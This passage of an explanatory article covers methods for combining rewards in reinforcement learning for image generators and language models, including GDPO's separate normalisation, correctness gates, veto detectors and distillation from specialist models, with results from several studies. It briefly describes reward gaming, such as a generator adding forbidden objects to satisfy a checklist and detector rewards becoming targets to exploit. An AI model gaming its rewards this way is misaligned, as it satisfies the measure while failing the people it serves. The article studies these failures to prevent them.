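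Precision also combines correctness with necessity, so its rise from 46.6% to 53.2% could come mostly from cutting unnecessary sentences. When GPT-5.4 rated the two qualities separately on the same 1-to-7 scale, answers from the model trained with the precision term scored 0.76 points higher for factual correctness than those from the model trained on coverage alone. Compared with the starting model's answers, those from the precision-trained model were more complete and safer, but about equally accurate.

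## How can rewards for polish and correctness be combined?

Training only for correctness can also disappoint people. When Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a faithfulness checklist alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred its pictures to the original generator's only 36.6% of the time. In their examples, the trained generator washed out detail and dropped scenery and styles named in the prompts.

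Adding more rewards doesn't necessarily help. The generator mentioned earlier that won only 29% of comparisons had learned from two preference scores, a prompt-matching score and, in some stages, a GenEval or text-recognition reward. A generator trained with a simpler mix of one preference reward and the checklist won 58.9%, so how developers combine rewards seems to matter a lot.

### When one score drowns out the other

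The obvious method is to add the scores, but if one reward varies much more than the other within a group of outputs, it determines most of the ranking. Suppose a generator makes four pictures for a prompt that asks for five cats, and the checklist has two questions: are there cats, and are there five?

| Picture | Preference | Checklist | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
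|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| five cats, dull light | 5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | −1.15 | +0.32 |
| four cats, sunlit | 7 | 0.5 | 7.5 | +1.61 | +0.84 |
| four cats, ordinary light | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.23 | −0.58 |
| three cats, ordinary light | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | −0.23 | −0.58 |

The only correct picture has the lowest sum, so GRPO would make it less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately before adding them:

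advantage = w₁ × (reward₁ − mean₁) / deviation₁ + w₂ × (reward₂ − mean₂) / deviation₂

Each mean and standard deviation comes from the group's scores on that reward alone, and the developer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. With equal weights, the five-cat picture now has a positive advantage. The sunlit four-cat picture still comes first, but doubling the checklist's weight would put the five-cat picture ahead.

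Separate normalisation also keeps information that GRPO discards. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one output fails both checks, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the rate of correct formatting was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These are averages over five runs.

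Ban, Xie and colleagues used GDPO to train FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and their checklist together. After 1,250 steps, faithfulness had risen by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The researchers don't establish why the combination did better.

The improvement also appeared on their 310 hard prompts. The share of requirements met rose from 0.446 to 0.529 on FLUX.1-dev and from 0.328 to 0.405 on SD3.5-Medium, each a gain of about two and a half requirements per picture. People preferred the combined SD3.5-Medium model to the one trained on PickScore alone in 56.2% of 274 votes.

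However, separate normalisation may not explain the gains. Ban, Xie and colleagues compared it with a plain sum of the same two rewards on SD3.5-Medium. Separate normalisation won 51.3% of overall comparisons, which could easily be chance. The plain sum won 57.2% on faithfulness, but that figure is approximate because the researchers extracted the verdicts from the judge's written reasons with a keyword search that missed 30–40% of the verdicts.

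A likely explanation is that PickScore varies very little, so the checklist had more influence in the plain sum and lost some of it when both rewards were put on the same scale. Normalising helps the correct picture in the cat example, where preference varies more, but it may do the opposite with PickScore. GDPO makes the weights reflect how much each reward influences training, but developers still have to decide how much faithfulness to give up for looks.

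They found the same trade-off when they replaced PickScore with a second set of yes-or-no questions about beauty, lighting and composition. The resulting model won 60.3% of faithfulness comparisons against the model trained with the PickScore combination but lost slightly overall, and training took about ten times as much computation.

Even a simple mix of rewards can prevent the worst faults that come from training on a single reward. *MammothModa2* (2025), a report on an image model from ByteDance, gives the example of an ambulance with lettering on its side. Training on text recognition alone made the words readable but enlarged the panel until the vehicle was distorted. Training on the preference reward HPSv3 alone produced overly intricate pictures. A linear mix of several rewards kept both the lettering and the ambulance's shape, although the report supports this with sample pictures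 rather than measurements.

### Style counts only if the answer is right

Rewards on the same scale can still differ in how easy they are to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a right answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Brevity is a matter of style that a model can learn quickly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell at first. This happened with both GRPO and GDPO.

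Lowering the weight on brevity did not reliably help. On a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight to three-quarters or half barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, and only a cut to one-quarter had a clear effect.

The researchers then made correctness a gate, so that a short answer earned the length point only if it was also right. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination:

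| Training | Right answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if right | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if right | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of GDPO and the gate kept accuracy at or above its starting level, and it still made most answers much shorter. The exam has just 30 problems, so the 2.3-point gain over the untrained model is uncertain. On an easier set of problems, adding the gate left GDPO's accuracy unchanged at 93.9%.

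For code, the team rewarded the share of tests passed and gave a length bonus only to programs that passed them all. With GDPO, the average pass rate on one set of contest problems rose from 47.3% to 65.8%, and the share of responses over the length limit fell from 83.0% to 14.3%. When the team added a third reward for programs that ran without crashing, crashes became rarer on all four problem sets, but the pass rate also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. A program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer, so the third reward may have shifted training somewhat away from correctness.

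A gate can also open gradually. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, multiplies the side rewards by:

gate = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

F1 measures how correct the answer is, from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer gets 73% of the side rewards, a half-correct one gets 31%, and a wrong one gets none. But the side rewards include penalties for waste and repetition, which also disappear when the answer is completely wrong, so a long-winded wrong answer scores no worse than a short one.

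*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, applies the gate to most of its rewards but not to the one for formatting. Good formatting earns only 0.10, while a right answer earns at least 0.25, so a well-formatted wrong answer can't outscore a badly formatted right one.

*H²R* (2026) compared different gates on mathematics problems. A right answer earned 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the reasoning behind it. A hard gate, under which wrong answers earned nothing, gave 45.65% accuracy, compared with 41.30% for a softer gate and 39.13% for no gate. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers scored highly for their reasoning. The accuracy figures match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the hard gate's lead over no gate may be only three problems.

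Hard gates are less practical when a request has many parts. Suppose a generator meets each of 18 requirements 85% of the time, independently. Only about 5% of its pictures would meet all 18, so a hard gate would withhold the preference reward from the other 95%. Gates are also hard to apply to most open-ended chatbot questions, because there is no answer key to check the responses against.

Ban, Xie and colleagues tried a less strict method for images. Their generator made eight pictures per prompt, and they kept only those that scored at or above the median on both PickScore and the checklist. They then fine-tuned the generator on the most faithful of these for each prompt, and repeated the process. At its best, this raised FLUX.1-dev's score on the hard prompts from 0.446 to 0.492, about half the gain from training on both rewards with GDPO.

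### Arena's recipe for images

In October 2026, Ban, Hsu and colleagues, a team at the company that runs Arena, published a more elaborate recipe for FLUX.2-dev. It begins with three rewards, which they normalise separately and weight equally:

- A preference reward, from a model trained on about 5 million Arena votes.
- A faithfulness checklist, which asks whether everything the prompt requested is there.
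- A constraint reward, which asks whether the picture is free of things the prompt ruled out or didn't request.

The constraint reward is included because a generator can satisfy a checklist by adding things the prompt rules out. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on the first two rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because a solid toy is easier for the judge to recognise.

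But many prompts leave room for additions. If someone asks for an Impressionist country road, flowers beside it are a reasonable artistic choice. When the constraint reward applied to every prompt, the background of one picture became flat white. The researchers therefore had a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applied the constraint reward only to the strict ones, about 31% of prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

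Next, they added detectors for the two faults from their failure audit, garbled or unrequested lettering and unwanted photorealism. The lettering detector takes one picture as input. The photorealism detector compares the picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because style drift is hard to detect in a single picture. Each detector applies only where its fault would conflict with the prompt.

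A detected fault triggers a veto:

preference after veto = preference − max(preference, 0)

Suppose a picture with a fault has normalised scores of +1.2 for preference and +0.3 for faithfulness. Its total would be 1.5, but a veto removes the preference score and leaves 0.3. A less attractive picture with no fault and scores of +0.5 and +0.3 now ranks higher, with a total of 0.8. The veto doesn't change negative preference scores, and pictures get no bonus for avoiding a fault.

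In the last step, the researchers combine two finished models, one trained with vetoes and one without, by averaging the changes that training made to their weights. This takes no further training. The table shows how often each version beat the original generator, according to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The first two columns of results use Arena's own prompts, and the last uses prompts from another benchmark.

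| Rewards | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore | 791 outside prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.6% |
| plus constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| plus constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| plus strict-only constraints and vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
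| average of the models with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Using the detectors as vetoes worked much better than rewarding the generator for passing them (63.5% versus 52.6%). According to the researchers, an added reward gives the generator a new target to exploit. For example, a picture with no lettering would always pass the test for garbled lettering.

The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, but they changed which comparisons the model won. Faithfulness accounted for 16% of its wins, up from 9%. The two models also lost on mostly different prompts. The model without vetoes clearly lost on 204 prompts and the model with them on 234, but only 92 of these were the same. This could explain why averaging the two models helped, while averaging two checkpoints from a single run reached only 64.4%.

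The evidence for restricting constraints to strict prompts is less consistent. With Arena's preference model, the restriction raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% with Gemini as the judge, but only from 55.6% to 56.2% with GPT-5.4. With PickScore, the improvement was clear with both judges.

More votes also helped. With preference models trained on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes, the version with strict-only constraints won 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1% of comparisons. The full set, roughly ten times larger than 500,000, raised this to 64.2%, a gain of about 3 points compared with 7 for the first tenfold increase. All these versions also used the checklist, so the gains don't contradict the earlier finding that millions of votes alone failed to protect faithfulness.

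Arena's users then compared the finished model with other generators in blind votes. It was rated 1,202, or 69 points above the original FLUX.2-dev. A 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The version of Ideogram 4 without vetoes gained about 20 points and passed every open model on the leaderboard. That gain is less certain because the new rating has a margin of error of 13 points.

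The ratings and win rates measure overall preference, not faithfulness. The live votes also come from the site that supplied the training votes, so the preference model was trained on the tastes of much the same audience. Each training result comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the best of five checkpoints using the same 1,000 Arena prompts on which they report the win rates. The averaged model was also the best on the outside prompts, which were not used to choose the checkpoint.

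### Separate specialists, then one model

Adding rewards to a single training run can undo earlier gains. Fang and colleagues showed this with SD3.5-Medium, which started with a GenEval score of 0.63 and text accuracy of 0.59.

| Rewards in training | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| GenEval and text | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GenEval, text and PickScore | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GenEval, text, PickScore and DeQA | 0.73 | 0.83 |

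Every added reward lowered the GenEval score, and the two rewards for looks also lowered text accuracy. Fang and colleagues blame conflicting updates, in which a change to the network that helps one goal harms another.

Flow-OPD instead trains a specialist model for each goal, then trains a single "student" model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The student starts either as a merger of the specialists' weights or as a model fine-tuned on their pictures. It then generates its own pictures. At each step from noise to image, a specialist chosen for the type of prompt computes its own next step from the student's unfinished picture, and training brings the student's step closer to the specialist's. For example, the composition specialist handles prompts about object positions, and the lettering specialist handles prompts about signs. Another specialist, trained for image quality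 and preference, guides the student on every prompt to keep its pictures attractive.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | DeQA image quality | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| composition specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 |
| lettering specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 |
| mixed rewards | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 |
| mixed rewards, starting from merged specialists | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 |
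| distilled student, starting from merged specialists | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 |

The student nearly matched each specialist at its own task. About half of its GenEval lead over the mixed-reward model came from starting with merged specialists, since giving the mixed-reward model the same start raised its score from 0.73 to 0.84. Some of the benefit carried over to T2I-CompBench++, where the student scored 0.684 for counting, compared with 0.639 for the mixed-reward model and 0.593 for the untrained generator.

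The comparison may favour distillation, because Fang and colleagues added the mixed rewards in fixed proportions and didn't normalise them separately. A GDPO run on the same rewards would be a stronger baseline. The distillation method also relies on sending each prompt to one specialist. That is easy when the prompts come from separate sets for composition, lettering and general appeal, but harder when a user wants five cats, a correctly spelled sign and late sunlight in the same picture.
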